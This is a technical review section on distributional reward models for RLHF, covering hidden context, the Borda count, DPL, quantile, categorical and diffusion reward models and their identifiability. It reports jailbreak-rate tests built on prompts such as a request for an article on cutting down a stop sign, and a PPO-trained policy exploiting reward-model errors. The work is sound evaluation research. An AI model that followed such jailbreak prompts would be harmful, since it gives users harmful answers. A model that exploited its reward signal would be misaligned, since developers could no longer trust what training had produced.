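The researchers prove that the two rankings agree if hidden context acts like ordinary noise, meaning that each response's value is its average plus a random amount drawn independently from the same distribution for every response. The shape of the distribution must also meet a mild condition, which normal and uniform noise both satisfy. A developer whose annotators share the same goals and are merely careless can therefore expect the fitted ranking to be roughly right.

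The college example breaks the condition because the value of the grant information differs by 11 points between the two groups, while the value of leaving it out is the same for both.

It is tempting to blame the failure on the majority, who preferred the option with the lower average. But the rankings can differ even when the majority favours the option with the higher average in every pair. The paper proves this with three options, here called D, E and F:

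| Option | Value | Average value | Head-to-head wins | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 in 60% of contexts, otherwise 0 | 6 | 60% against E, 60% against F | 60% |
| E | 3 in 90% of contexts, otherwise 1 | 2.8 | 40% against D, 90% against F | 65% |
| F | always 2 | 2 | 40% against D, 10% against E | 25% |

D has more than twice the average value of E and beats it head to head, yet the fitted reward ranks E first. E gains most of its advantage by reliably beating F, even though their values differ only slightly. Halpern and colleagues describe a general tendency to favour broadly acceptable responses over strongly supported ones, and mention the classic complaint that this rewards bland answers.

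### How annotators can gain by misreporting

Voting theorists have long known that people can gain under the Borda count by lying about their preferences, and the theorem shows that reward models have the same problem.

Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, A, C. If everyone is honest, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and all of those with C, for an average of 80%. B averages 70%, so A comes first. Now suppose the 40% falsely report that they prefer C to A, but still answer honestly about A and B. A then wins only 60% of its comparisons with C, and its average falls to 60%. B still averages 70%, so the 40% get their preferred response ranked first.

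Paid annotators may not care enough about the result to misreport their preferences, but customers or organised groups might. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that people can gain by misreporting even under two methods designed for annotators with different preferences, Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF. In the worst case, a single strategic annotator can make the policy learned by Pessimistic Social Welfare almost arbitrarily bad.

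### Two ways to predict a distribution

DPL aims to predict how the value of a response varies with the hidden context. This variation differs from uncertainty due to limited data, which shrinks as a developer collects more. If half of all people love a response and half hate it, the predicted spread should remain wide no matter how many comparisons the developer collects.

The mean-and-variance model has two outputs for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and treats the value as normally distributed. To avoid confusion with the deviation, let Φ stand for the cumulative normal curve, which plays the part that the logistic function plays in the Bradley-Terry model. The loss when a person prefers a to b is

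loss = −log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)).

The fraction is the difference between the two responses' mean values divided by the standard deviation of the difference in their values. A wider spread for either response therefore moves the predicted probability of choosing one over the other closer to 50%.

Suppose response J has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while response S has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The means differ by 0.5, and the standard deviation of the difference is √4.25, or 2.06. The model therefore predicts that people will prefer J about 60% of the time, since Φ(0.5/2.06) = Φ(0.24) = 0.60. The loss is 0.52 if J wins the comparison and 0.91 if S wins.

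J also has the higher mean, so a policy trained on the mean would favour it. But S is much better at the 1st percentile, which is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean: −0.66 for S and −3.65 for J. The ranking switches at the 37th percentile, where the two values are equal. A developer can use the same trained model to rank responses by their average or by their values in unfavourable contexts. This isn't possible with an ordinary reward model, which gives each response only one number.

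The categorical model drops the assumption of a normal curve. It uses n evenly spaced values u₁ to uₙ and predicts a probability p for each one. The loss when a person prefers a to b is

loss = −log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) p(uⱼ | b) w(i, j),

where w is 1 if uᵢ is greater than uⱼ, 0 if it is smaller and ½ if the two are equal. The double sum is the probability that a value drawn for a beats one drawn for b. If a has a 60% chance of being worth 1 and a 40% chance of being worth 0, while b is always worth 0.5, then a wins 60% of the time and the loss is 0.51. This model can represent opinion with two peaks, which a normal curve cannot.

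Both versions need only small changes to a standard reward model. The researchers replaced the final layer's single output with two outputs for the first version and ten for the second. They also added a small bonus for spreading out the probabilities in the categorical model, because this made training more stable.

Training also yields a measure of how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset. The researchers borrow r², the share of variation that a regression explains:

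r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within responses).

An r² of 1 means that the response alone determines its value, while an r² of 0.5 means that half of the variation comes from hidden context. In a dataset with only J and S, the variance of the means would be 0.06 and the average variance within responses 2.13, so r² would be about 0.03. Comparisons can't determine the overall scale of the values, but r² doesn't depend on it, since doubling every mean and standard deviation would change neither the predicted choices nor r².

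### What the extra outputs can express

The extra outputs let DPL describe data that a Bradley-Terry model can't. Xing's three win rates, for example, are 60% for A over B, 60% for A over C and 88% for B over C. If A has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 100, B has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and C has a mean of 0 with almost no spread, the mean-and-variance model predicts 59%, 60% and 88%, nearly matching all three.

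The Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first. This DPL fit ranks A first by mean, in line with the majorities, but C first by the values at the bottom 1%. A better fit to people's choices therefore doesn't determine what to train a policy on.

The mean-and-variance model still can't represent a cycle of majorities, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. The categorical model can represent one, just as three dice can be numbered so that the first usually beats the second, the second usually beats the third, and the third usually beats the first.

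The losses of both versions also treat the values of the two responses as independent draws, although one person in one context judged both. Suppose half of all annotators value two similar responses at 10 and 10.1, and the other half value them at −10 and −9.9. Everyone prefers the second response, but two independent draws would favour it only 75% of the time. DPL can therefore match the unanimous choices only by learning the wrong distributions. It would probably make the spread too narrow, which would hide the disagreement that DPL is meant to detect.

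DPL ignores who made each choice, which causes a further problem when behaviour unfolds over several steps. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two equally large groups and three states. The first two states are each worth 1 to the first group and 0 to the second, and the third is worth 0 to the first group and 1 to the second. Every state therefore has the same distribution of values. A route through the first two states gives the first group 2 and the second group nothing, while a route through the last two gives each group 1. DPL cannot distinguish the unfair route from the fair one. The researchers accept that this is not an issue when a language model writes a single response, because the risk then depends only on the distribution for that response.

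### The test on helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. Pooling the two parts turns the objective behind each choice into hidden context.

At first, reward models could infer the annotators' objective from the prompt, because most prompts in the helpfulness part of the dataset were innocent requests, while most in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the objective, the researchers picked half of the comparisons at random and had GPT-3.5 relabel them according to the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time. Because the relabelling added hidden context, the experiment shows what effects hidden context can have,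 but not how much of it the original dataset contained.

They then looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Alexander Wei and colleagues had found that many jailbreaks succeed by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. One asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Siththaranjan and colleagues took 187 pairs of real chatbot responses to such prompts, one safe and one harmful in each pair. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often, for ordinary prompts, the model gives the higher score to the response that human annotators judged more helpful.

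All the reward models were versions of Llama 2 7B. "Risk-averse" means that the researchers ranked each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean.

| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
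| Mean-and-variance DPL, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without risk aversion, both DPL models did worse than the standard one. One possible reason is that the Borda count already penalizes divisive responses, as it did D in the table of three options. DPL represents the disagreement in the spread instead, so a harmful response that narrowly wins on helpfulness can keep a high mean. In the stop-sign example, the mean-and-variance model gave the harmful response both a higher mean and a wider spread, much like J and S.

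Risk aversion reversed the result, cutting the categorical model's jailbreak rate to about half that of the standard model without changing its helpfulness accuracy. The improvement for the mean-and-variance model is less certain. Its rate of 20.3% differs from the standard model's 25.1% by nine pairs out of 187, which could easily be chance, while the categorical model's 13.4% differs by 22 pairs. Both rates are still well above the 3.7% of the model trained only on harmlessness. DPL is meant for cases where nobody recorded which objective each label was based on. A developer who has that information could instead train two reward models and combine them explicitly.

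The r² values also moved in the expected direction:

| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the objectives lowered r² in both versions. But r² was 0.53 both for a dataset with mixed objectives and for one with a single objective, so a developer would need to compare an r² value with values from the same kind of model on other data to interpret it. The bonus for spreading out probabilities probably explains part of why the categorical model's values are lower.

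These 2023 experiments tested only reward models, without training a policy on them, so the jailbreak rate is not the rate at which a chatbot would produce harmful answers. Training a policy would be a harder test, because training would push the policy toward responses that score well at the bottom 1%, including ones that score well by mistake.

### What later comparisons found

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues reused the jailbreak test for their method, POPL. POPL starts with a large set of candidate reward functions and treats each recorded choice as a test that a candidate can pass or fail. It goes through the choices in random order, keeping only the candidates that pass each one, until one candidate is left. Repeating this with different orders produces a varied set of reward functions, each of which may suit a different group.

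Ranking responses by their average reward across POPL's set gave a jailbreak rate of 17.6%, compared with 25.1% or more for the models in the earlier table that were trained on both kinds of label and used without risk aversion. Ranking by the 10th percentile across the set lowered POPL's rate to 15.0%, while risk-averse categorical DPL had a rate of 13.4%. Helpfulness accuracy was about 66% in all three cases. The two risk-averse methods differ by only three pairs, so this test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

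DPL does much worse when the goal is to predict what a particular person wants. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, built a dataset with two simulated users, one who cares about helpfulness and one who cares about honesty, and kept only the comparisons on which they disagreed. DPL predicted 49.6% of choices correctly with GPT-2 and 49.5% with Llama 2 7B, about the same as a Bradley-Terry model or random guessing. Their own model, which also received a few of the user's earlier choices, reached 74.8% and 76.4%.

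The comparison is a little unfair to DPL, because no model that ignores who is choosing can do much better than chance when two users always disagree. But it does show that DPL's predicted distributions can indicate that people disagree about a response without identifying which people would like it.

The same gap affected policies trained in a simulated maze where users wanted a robot to reach different goals. The policy trained on DPL's rewards settled on a wrong goal and served none of the users well. Developers who can link choices to the people who made them have several alternatives, including PAL, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses alongside DPL. PAL places preferences in a shared space, learns reward functions for individuals or subgroups, and can adapt to a new user from a few examples.

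The evidence for DPL is better on spotting disagreement, which is closer to its purpose. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) used datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. Reward models with a single output gave similar rewards whether annotators agreed or split on a pair. All the distributional models were good at identifying divisive responses, but one was the only system to fall behind in predicting which response people preferred. This was a mean-and-variance baseline trained much like DPL, with a log loss and independent values. A version trained with a loss based on KL divergence did better on both tasks.

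*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later study that did train policies, compared an ordinary mean-and-variance model with Bradley-Terry models on four datasets that record split votes. Neither type was consistently better on RewardBench, which tests how accurately reward models rank responses. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the mean-and-variance model scored 73.2% against 71.7% for Bradley-Terry after training on one dataset, and 78.7% against 79.4% after training on another.

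The researchers then used models trained on the first dataset as rewards for a small language model, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. When they generated several responses and picked the one with the highest reward, the mean-and-variance and Bradley-Terry models performed similarly. Under PPO, the policy trained with the mean-and-variance model quickly got worse because it learned to exploit errors in the reward. The same happened with a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes, but not with one trained on the actual vote shares, so Bradley-Terry was the safer choice for a developer who has those shares.

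Part of the trouble was that the predicted mean and spread were strongly correlated, so the spread added little information. Fang and colleagues reduced this correlation by adding two rough labels for each response: whether it clears a low bar for quality and whether it clears a high one. With these labels, PPO training remained stable, and picking responses by a lower quantile worked better than by the mean. The labels came from an existing reward model or from AI judges, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information about quality rather than the better estimate of the spread.

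## Quantile, categorical and diffusion reward models

The categorical version of DPL can already represent a distribution of opinion with two peaks. Later reward models do so with quantiles, other sets of categories or diffusion, which starts from random values and gradually removes noise. But even a flexible model needs data that show how opinion is distributed. Without such data, training still produces a distribution, and a developer could mistake its shape for disagreement among people.

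### Disagreement and model uncertainty

A predicted distribution can be wide because people disagree about the response or because the model is uncertain how they would rate it. Suppose five people rate a blunt joke 1 out of 5 and another five rate it 5. A perfect model would give 1 and 5 equal probability. Now suppose everyone would rate a certain proof 5, but the model can't evaluate the proof and predicts the same even split.

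Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. Better data or a better model would reduce epistemic uncertainty, so a stronger model might resolve the uncertainty about the proof. For the joke, the developer has to decide whose taste to serve.

Repeated ratings of the same response show whether people disagree about it. Most rating datasets contain only one score per response, so a model has to learn the spread of scores by pooling responses that it represents similarly. If half of a group of similar responses received a 1 and the other half a 5, people may disagree about all of them. Alternatively, people may agree about each response, and the half rated 1 may contain an error that the model doesn't detect.

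### Quantile regression

In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trained a quantile reward model (QRM) on numerical ratings. A language model with 8 billion parameters, kept frozen during training, turns the prompt and response into a vector. For each of 19 rated attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code style, separate linear layers predict 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

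The loss for quantile τ, given a rating y and a prediction q, is

loss = τ(y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise.

The loss for the 10th percentile penalizes predicting too high nine times as much as predicting too low by the same amount. Suppose similar responses receive a rating of 0.2 three times and 0.9 seven times. Predicting 0.2 then gives a total loss of 0.49 and predicting 0.9 gives 1.89, so the estimate of the 10th percentile converges to 0.2. For the median, the same predictions give losses of 2.45 and 1.05, so the estimate converges to 0.9. Together, the quantiles can represent both groups of ratings.

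A second network takes only the prompt as input and assigns each attribute a weight. QRM multiplies each attribute's quantiles by its weight and adds the results across attributes, which gives 19 quantiles for the whole response. It trains this second network on preference pairs, using a Bradley-Terry loss on the mean of the combined distribution.

This way of combining attributes can hide a conflict between them. If a response always scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the weights are equal, every combined quantile is 0.5. The response then looks uncontroversial, although people who care about different attributes would judge it very differently. QRM also fits each quantile separately, so the predicted 10th percentile can be higher than the 20th.

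Dorka describes the spread as aleatoric uncertainty, but the data only partly support this. The model pools single ratings of similar responses, so the spread also includes real differences in quality that the frozen vector does not capture. Many of the ratings come from AI judges, including those in UltraFeedback, the largest dataset. Dorka leaves for future work training on conflicting ratings of the same response from several people.

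Dorka also trained two policies, one on QRM's mean and one on a curved function that gives low values more weight. The second policy had higher scores from the 5th to the 25th percentile and a similar mean. But QRM produced both the training rewards and the final scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would judge fewer responses to be bad.

### Categories and ordinal scores

*Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents DPRM, a model that takes a prompt and response and predicts the share of people who would choose each of six categories. Each category has a fixed value.

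| | Helpful | Neutral | Not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Harmful | −1 | −1.5 | −3 |

The loss is the optimal transport distance between the predicted and target shares. Turning one into the other means moving probability between categories, and each move adds the amount moved times the difference between the categories' values. The loss is the smallest possible total. Suppose 90% of people find a response helpful and harmless, and 10% find it neutral and harmless. If the model wrongly puts the 10% in "not helpful, harmless", the loss is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. If it puts them in "not helpful, harmful", the loss is 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for categories, would treat the two errors alike.

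The fixed values also prevent DPRM from learning to distinguish a useless response from a useful but dangerous one. "Not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" both have a value of −1, so moving probability between them doesn't change the loss.

Li and colleagues had no data in which many people judged each response, so they built the targets by asking a commercial language model to estimate how a diverse public would divide. They then had the model play characters such as a strict scientist and an impulsive teenager, and added each character's choice to the estimated shares as one more vote. DPRM's spread therefore reflects one AI model's estimate of how people disagree, not disagreement measured among real people.

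Human judges compared responses from five Llama 2 7B policies and chose the DPRM policy's response as the best 29.7% of the time, compared with 17.0% for a policy trained with a Bradley-Terry reward model. They chose the response of a policy trained with DPRM's labels but a cross-entropy loss 17.8% of the time, so predicting a distribution evidently gave little advantage over the Bradley-Terry model by itself. All the DPRM policies maximised the mean reward.

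*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from ordinary pairs. Its model, OPRM, prompts a language model to rate a response from 1 to 9 and reads the probability of each digit as the next token, so it needs no new output layer. The loss is

loss = −log Σₛ P(chosen response scores s) × P(rejected response scores below s).

This loss is close to categorical DPL's, but it counts a tie as a wrong prediction instead of half a correct one. The paper proves that moving some of the chosen response's probability to a higher score never increases the loss. If the rejected response has a 20% chance of scoring 6, moving 10% of the chosen response's probability from 6 to 7 raises the predicted chance of the observed choice by 2 percentage points. Moving the rejected response's probability to a lower score never increases the loss either. Each comparison therefore pushes the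 two distributions towards opposite ends of the scale, even if both responses are good.

The paper interprets a wide distribution as low confidence and proposes using its shape to capture annotator disagreement. Preference pairs alone don't justify the second interpretation. If people split evenly between A and B, the loss is lowest when A always scores 5 and B scores 1 or 9 with equal chance, but it is just as low with A and B swapped, so the data don't show which response is divisive, or whether either is.

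A second training method, region flooding tuning, adds labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" for scores of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. This anchors the scale, but a single label per response still gives no information about disagreement. To assess the model's own uncertainty, the paper measured calibration error on RewardBench, which is the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. With the labels, the 32-billion-parameter model's calibration error fell from 10.6% to 5.2%.

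### Score distributions from a reasoning judge

*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to generated images. A teacher model with 27 billion parameters is given the prompt and the image, and writes out its reasoning before giving a score. Its probabilities for the possible score tokens form a distribution over scores. A student with 9 billion parameters learns to predict that distribution without the reasoning, by minimising the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to its own. The student produces one token per score, while models that write out their reasoning need about 750.

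The teacher learns from human scores on a scale from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Reinforcement learning rewards it when its mean score is close to the human score. Training also includes a cross-entropy loss on the human score and a penalty when the gap between the teacher's scores for two images differs from the gap between the human scores. A Bradley-Terry loss would keep widening the teacher's gap even after it matched the human one.

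Each training image usually has one human score, so Jin and colleagues describe the spread as the model's uncertainty over neighbouring scores. Each test image had several scores, but Jin and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest before combining the rest. This removes outliers and some of the disagreement that a distribution could have captured. Their main tests measure how closely the model's mean score matches the human scores and their ranking.

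The student that copied the teacher's score distribution agreed with human preferences on 88.6% of pairs, close to the teacher's 89.6%. A student of the same size that produced its own reasoning and learned from the teacher's feedback on it reached 83.1%. No student was trained on the teacher's mean score alone, so it is unknown how much the spread of the distribution contributed. The mean is more precise than a written score, because means of 3.8 and 4.2 would both be written as 4. Jin and colleagues found that using the mean improved training.

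### How a diffusion reward model works

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents DRM, a model that generates possible rewards much as an image generator produces pictures. It doesn't require choosing quantiles or categories in advance.

DRM's encoder is FsfairX, a Llama 3 reward model with its scalar output layer removed. The encoder stays frozen and turns the prompt and response into a vector. A small network called the head, with about 12 million parameters, then learns to remove noise from ratings. During training, DRM takes a rating r₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

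r_t = √ᾱ · r₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε.

ᾱ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise level t rises. If the rating is 0.8, ᾱ is 0.64 and the noise is 0.5, the mixture of rating and noise is √0.64 × 0.8 + √0.36 × 0.5 = 0.94. The head receives 0.94, the noise level and the encoder's vector, and predicts the noise, 0.5. The loss is the squared error of that prediction.

To score a new response, DRM starts from random noise and removes it in ten steps. If similar responses in the training data had ratings near 0.2 or near 0.9, different samples of starting noise can lead to either value. DRM draws 32 rewards in parallel and normally averages them, though a developer could use their standard deviation or a quantile instead. Scoring a response takes 64 milliseconds, compared with 39 for FsfairX with its original scalar head.

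The sampler also uses classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the influence of the text. The head makes one prediction with the encoder's vector and one with a blank in its place. DRM multiplies the difference by 7 and adds it to the blank prediction. If the predictions are 0.3 and 0.2, the sampler uses 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. Because of this guidance, the 32 draws don't follow the distribution that the head learned.

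On RewardBench 2, where most tasks involve picking the best of four responses, removing the exaggeration lowered accuracy from 65.6% to 57.6%. Using 100 denoising steps, which should follow the learned process more closely, lowered it to 49.4%. The settings that rank responses best therefore probably don't reproduce the learned distribution most faithfully.

### Ratings, pairs and made-up targets

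Wang and colleagues trained two versions. The first used 569,000 rated samples covering the same 19 attributes as QRM. Each sample has ratings for only some attributes, and the loss ignores the rest. The spread again comes from pooling similar responses, so it reflects both disagreement and differences between those responses that the encoder misses.

The second version used 273,000 preference pairs. Pairs contain no ratings to add noise to, so the researchers made up targets of 0.5 for the preferred response and −0.5 for the rejected one. This margin of 1 is the same whether the preferred response was slightly better or much better.

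These targets can produce two peaks even when everyone agrees. Suppose everyone ranks a group of mediocre responses above the bad ones and below the good ones. A mediocre response receives 0.5 when it is compared with a bad response and −0.5 when it is compared with a good one, so the head learns a distribution with peaks at both values.

This version also has a Bradley-Terry loss on the denoised rewards, which penalizes spread. If the difference between two responses' estimated rewards is always 1, the average loss is 0.31. If it is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, the average loss is 0.41. Averaging 32 draws instead of using one raised this version's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 64.4% to 65.7%, and that of the version trained on ratings from 56.5% to 65.6%. The smaller gain suggests that the pair-trained version's draws vary much less in ways that affect its rankings.

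### A check against repeated human ratings

To test whether the spread matches real disagreement, Wang and colleagues used a dataset in which several people had rated the same responses from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, 43% of responses had ratings at least two points apart, and 24% had both low and high ratings. They compared these ratings with draws from the version of DRM trained on ratings, using three measures of distance, where lower values mean a closer match.

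| Prediction | Helpfulness: Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 | Correctness: Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRM | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Same overall distribution for every response | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
| Single value | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

The Wasserstein distance is the average number of rating points that probability must move to turn the predicted distribution into the observed one. DRM did best on all three measures for helpfulness, but the fixed distribution beat it on two of the three for correctness. Wasserstein distance also falls when a model gets the average rating right, so DRM's lead alone doesn't show that its spread is accurate. A stronger baseline would have been a good scalar prediction with a typical amount of spread around it, or a trained quantile model,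 but the table of results includes neither.

A more direct test of shape measured how often DRM's draws for helpfulness formed separate groups. They did so for 38% of responses whose human ratings differed by at most one point, 56% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63% of those whose ratings included both low and high scores. DRM therefore detects some real disagreement, but a developer who treated separate groups as a sign of disagreement would get many false alarms and miss over a third of the responses with both low and high scores.

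### Rejecting uncertain cases and penalising spread

A system that can decline to judge may need only a rough measure of uncertainty. For each pair of responses, Wang and colleagues estimated the probability p that a reward sampled for one exceeds a reward sampled for the other, and defined uncertainty as 1 − |2p − 1|. If p is 0.6, the uncertainty is 0.8, and if p is 0.95, it is 0.1. When choosing among several responses, they used the probability that the second-ranked response's sampled reward exceeds that of the top-ranked response.

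Rejecting the most uncertain 30% of cases raised accuracy on the remaining helpfulness pairs in RMB, another benchmark, from 80.8% to 88.1%, and accuracy at picking correct solutions to MATH problems from 50.8% to 57.0%. MATH problems have objectively right answers, so the uncertainty that helped there was mostly the model's own. A scalar model can also decline to judge when two scores are close. Wang and colleagues did not report a comparison with this method, so it's unclear how much of the improvement requires a distribution.

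They also ranked responses by a lower confidence bound, the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations. Like ranking by the 1st percentile, this can favour a response with a lower mean but a narrower spread. The bound improved accuracy in every setting they reported, but by less than 0.4 percentage points. With 32 candidate answers per question, for example, average accuracy on tasks with checkable answers rose from 57.6% to 57.8%.

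### How much the distribution adds

The fairest comparisons keep the encoder and most of the training data the same. ArmoRM, the scalar counterpart to both QRM and DRM, predicts one value for each of the 19 attributes and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt.

| Distributional model | Scalar counterpart | Test | Distributional | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | ArmoRM | RewardBench | 91.2 | 90.8 |
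| OPRM | Same 7B model, Bradley-Terry loss | Role-play, trained on role-play data | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| OPRM | Same 7B model, Bradley-Terry loss | Role-play, general data added | 68.1 | 66.3 |
| DRM, trained on ratings | ArmoRM | Average of five benchmark scores | 63.9 | 61.9 |

With a 32-billion-parameter model, OPRM outperformed the Bradley-Terry loss by 1.1 to 2.1 points. In the third comparison, a Bradley-Terry loss with an added margin scored 67.9, nearly matching OPRM.

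Wang and colleagues report a larger advantage for DRM over ArmoRM, 66.2 to 62.3. Their average includes RMB, which contains both pairs and harder questions with several candidates. DRM's RMB score covers only the pairs, while the other models' scores appear to mix the two, so the table above leaves RMB out. On RMB's harder questions alone, DRM beats ArmoRM 63.8 to 56.7.

The paper also describes its comparison with QRM as matched, but the QRM version it tested uses Llama 3.1 rather than DRM's encoder. Without RMB, QRM leads DRM 64.7 to 63.9. FsfairX, which has DRM's encoder and a scalar head but different training data, scores 63.1. The researchers chose DRM's settings using RewardBench 2, which is one of the five scores, but ArmoRM still beat DRM on it, 66.5 to 65.6.

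Even DRM's two-point lead over ArmoRM may not come from modelling a distribution. DRM's head is a small transformer, while ArmoRM predicts its attributes with a linear layer. Comparing DRM with a scalar head of the same size would be a better test.

Data seem to matter more than predicting a distribution. QRM took its encoder from a Bradley-Terry model that scored 83.6 on RewardBench, and ArmoRM's ratings and prompt-dependent weights raised that to 90.8 before QRM added quantiles. DRM also depends heavily on varied ratings. It scored 63.9 on RewardBench 2 with 284,000 samples covering all 19 attributes, but 54.6 with 240,000 samples covering only UltraFeedback's five.

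DRM's policy training has the same ambiguity. Wang and colleagues used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter language model separately with each reward model, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the score rose from 59.4 before training to 71.5 with ArmoRM, 73.6 with FsfairX and 74.8 with DRM. On the harder Arena-Hard v2, the trained policies scored 1.0, 1.3 and 2.0, in the same order. But PPO received only the average of DRM's 32 draws across all 19 attributes, so training did not directly use the spread of the draws. This unweighted average also rewards verbosity, which is one of the attributes.

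## What pairwise choices can reveal about disagreement

A reward model that can represent any distribution still has to learn one from data, and pairwise choices leave much of it undetermined. In the college-aid example, the choices don't show how much the grant information is worth to poorer students, so they can't establish which option has the higher average value.

### How strongly people prefer

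Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any fixed procedure for turning pairwise comparisons into scores will, for some populations, rank responses differently from their true average utility. This holds even with unlimited comparisons of every pair.

The proof assumes that people always choose the response they value more, so a choice doesn't show how much more they value it. In practice, people choose less consistently when they value two responses almost equally, so how often one person picks A over B does show how much more that person values one than the other.

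Pooling many people's choices hides this information. Suppose 40% of all choices favour A. This could happen if everyone slightly prefers B to the same degree, with a gap of −0.4. It could also happen if 80% of people have a gap of −1.1 and choose A a quarter of the time, while the other 20% have a gap of +10 and almost always choose A. The average gap is −0.4 in the first case and +1.1 in the second.

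*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that this ambiguity is general. If the data don't record who answered, no method can always rank responses by their average value, whatever continuous formula links a person's choice to the gap in value they see between two responses. The paper also proves that methods that minimise an average loss over the records, as nearly all training does, cannot reliably estimate how much this gap varies between people. A DPL model still outputs a spread, but part of that number comes from the model's assumptions, such as that values are normally distributed and independent.

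### Means and spreads without a fixed scale

Even if those assumptions hold, pairwise choices don't determine the means and standard deviations. Fang and colleagues point out that adding a constant to all the means doesn't change any of the mean-and-variance model's predictions, and neither does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. In the earlier example, response J had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, response S had 0.5 and 0.5, and J won 60% of the time. Doubling all four numbers still gives 60%. Rewards in a Bradley-Terry model can't be rescaled this way without changing its predictions, because its formula fixes the amount of noise.

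This does little harm within a single prompt, because neither change alters which response has the higher mean or the higher value at any given percentile.

Rewards and their standard deviations are less reliable to compare across prompts. People only compare responses to the same prompt, so the rewards for each prompt can have their own additive constant and scale. A standard deviation of 2 on one prompt and 4 on another may then describe the same amount of disagreement, and a rule like "ask a human whenever the standard deviation exceeds 3" would be arbitrary. The dataset-wide measure r² has a similar weakness, because giving each prompt its own constant changes the variance of the means, and therefore r², without changing any predicted choice. Policy training is also affected, since doubling the rewards for one prompt has the same effect as halving the KL penalty there. In practice, a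 network uses the same parameters for every prompt, which limits how much the scales can differ, but the developer doesn't know what the scales are.

Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so one win rate has to determine two means and two standard deviations. If we swap the standard deviations of J and S, J still wins 60% of the time, but the ranking at the 1st percentile reverses, with J now ahead at −0.16 against −4.15 for S. A developer who ranks responses by a low percentile would therefore be relying on whatever the network has learned from similar responses to other prompts.

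People would have to compare at least four responses for the win rates to determine each response's mean and spread. After we set aside the free constant and scale, three responses have four unknowns but only three win rates, while four responses have six of each. Even four responses are not enough in special cases. If all the means are equal, for example, every win rate is 50% whatever the spreads.

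### Two anchor labels

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with their two rough labels for each response, which record whether it clears a low and a high bar for quality. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the values a response has to reach to pass the lower and the higher bar. If the response has mean μ and standard deviation s, its chance of passing a bar at τ is

Φ((μ − τ)/s).

Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the normal curve that match the two pass rates. Then

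s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1, and J passes the lower bar 84% of the time and the higher bar 50% of the time. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so s is 2 and μ is 1. The bars are the same for every prompt, which makes the results comparable across prompts. Their position matters because two bars that are too close together have nearly the same pass rate, and if a bar is extreme, almost every response passes it or almost every response fails it.

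The proof requires the share of people who would pass each response. Fang and colleagues instead derived the labels from a single score per response, setting the bars at two quantiles of the scores. A response with one fixed score either passes a bar or fails it, so with enough data, training on these labels would reduce its predicted spread towards zero. Any remaining spread reflects the split votes in the preference data and differences between responses that the network treats as similar.

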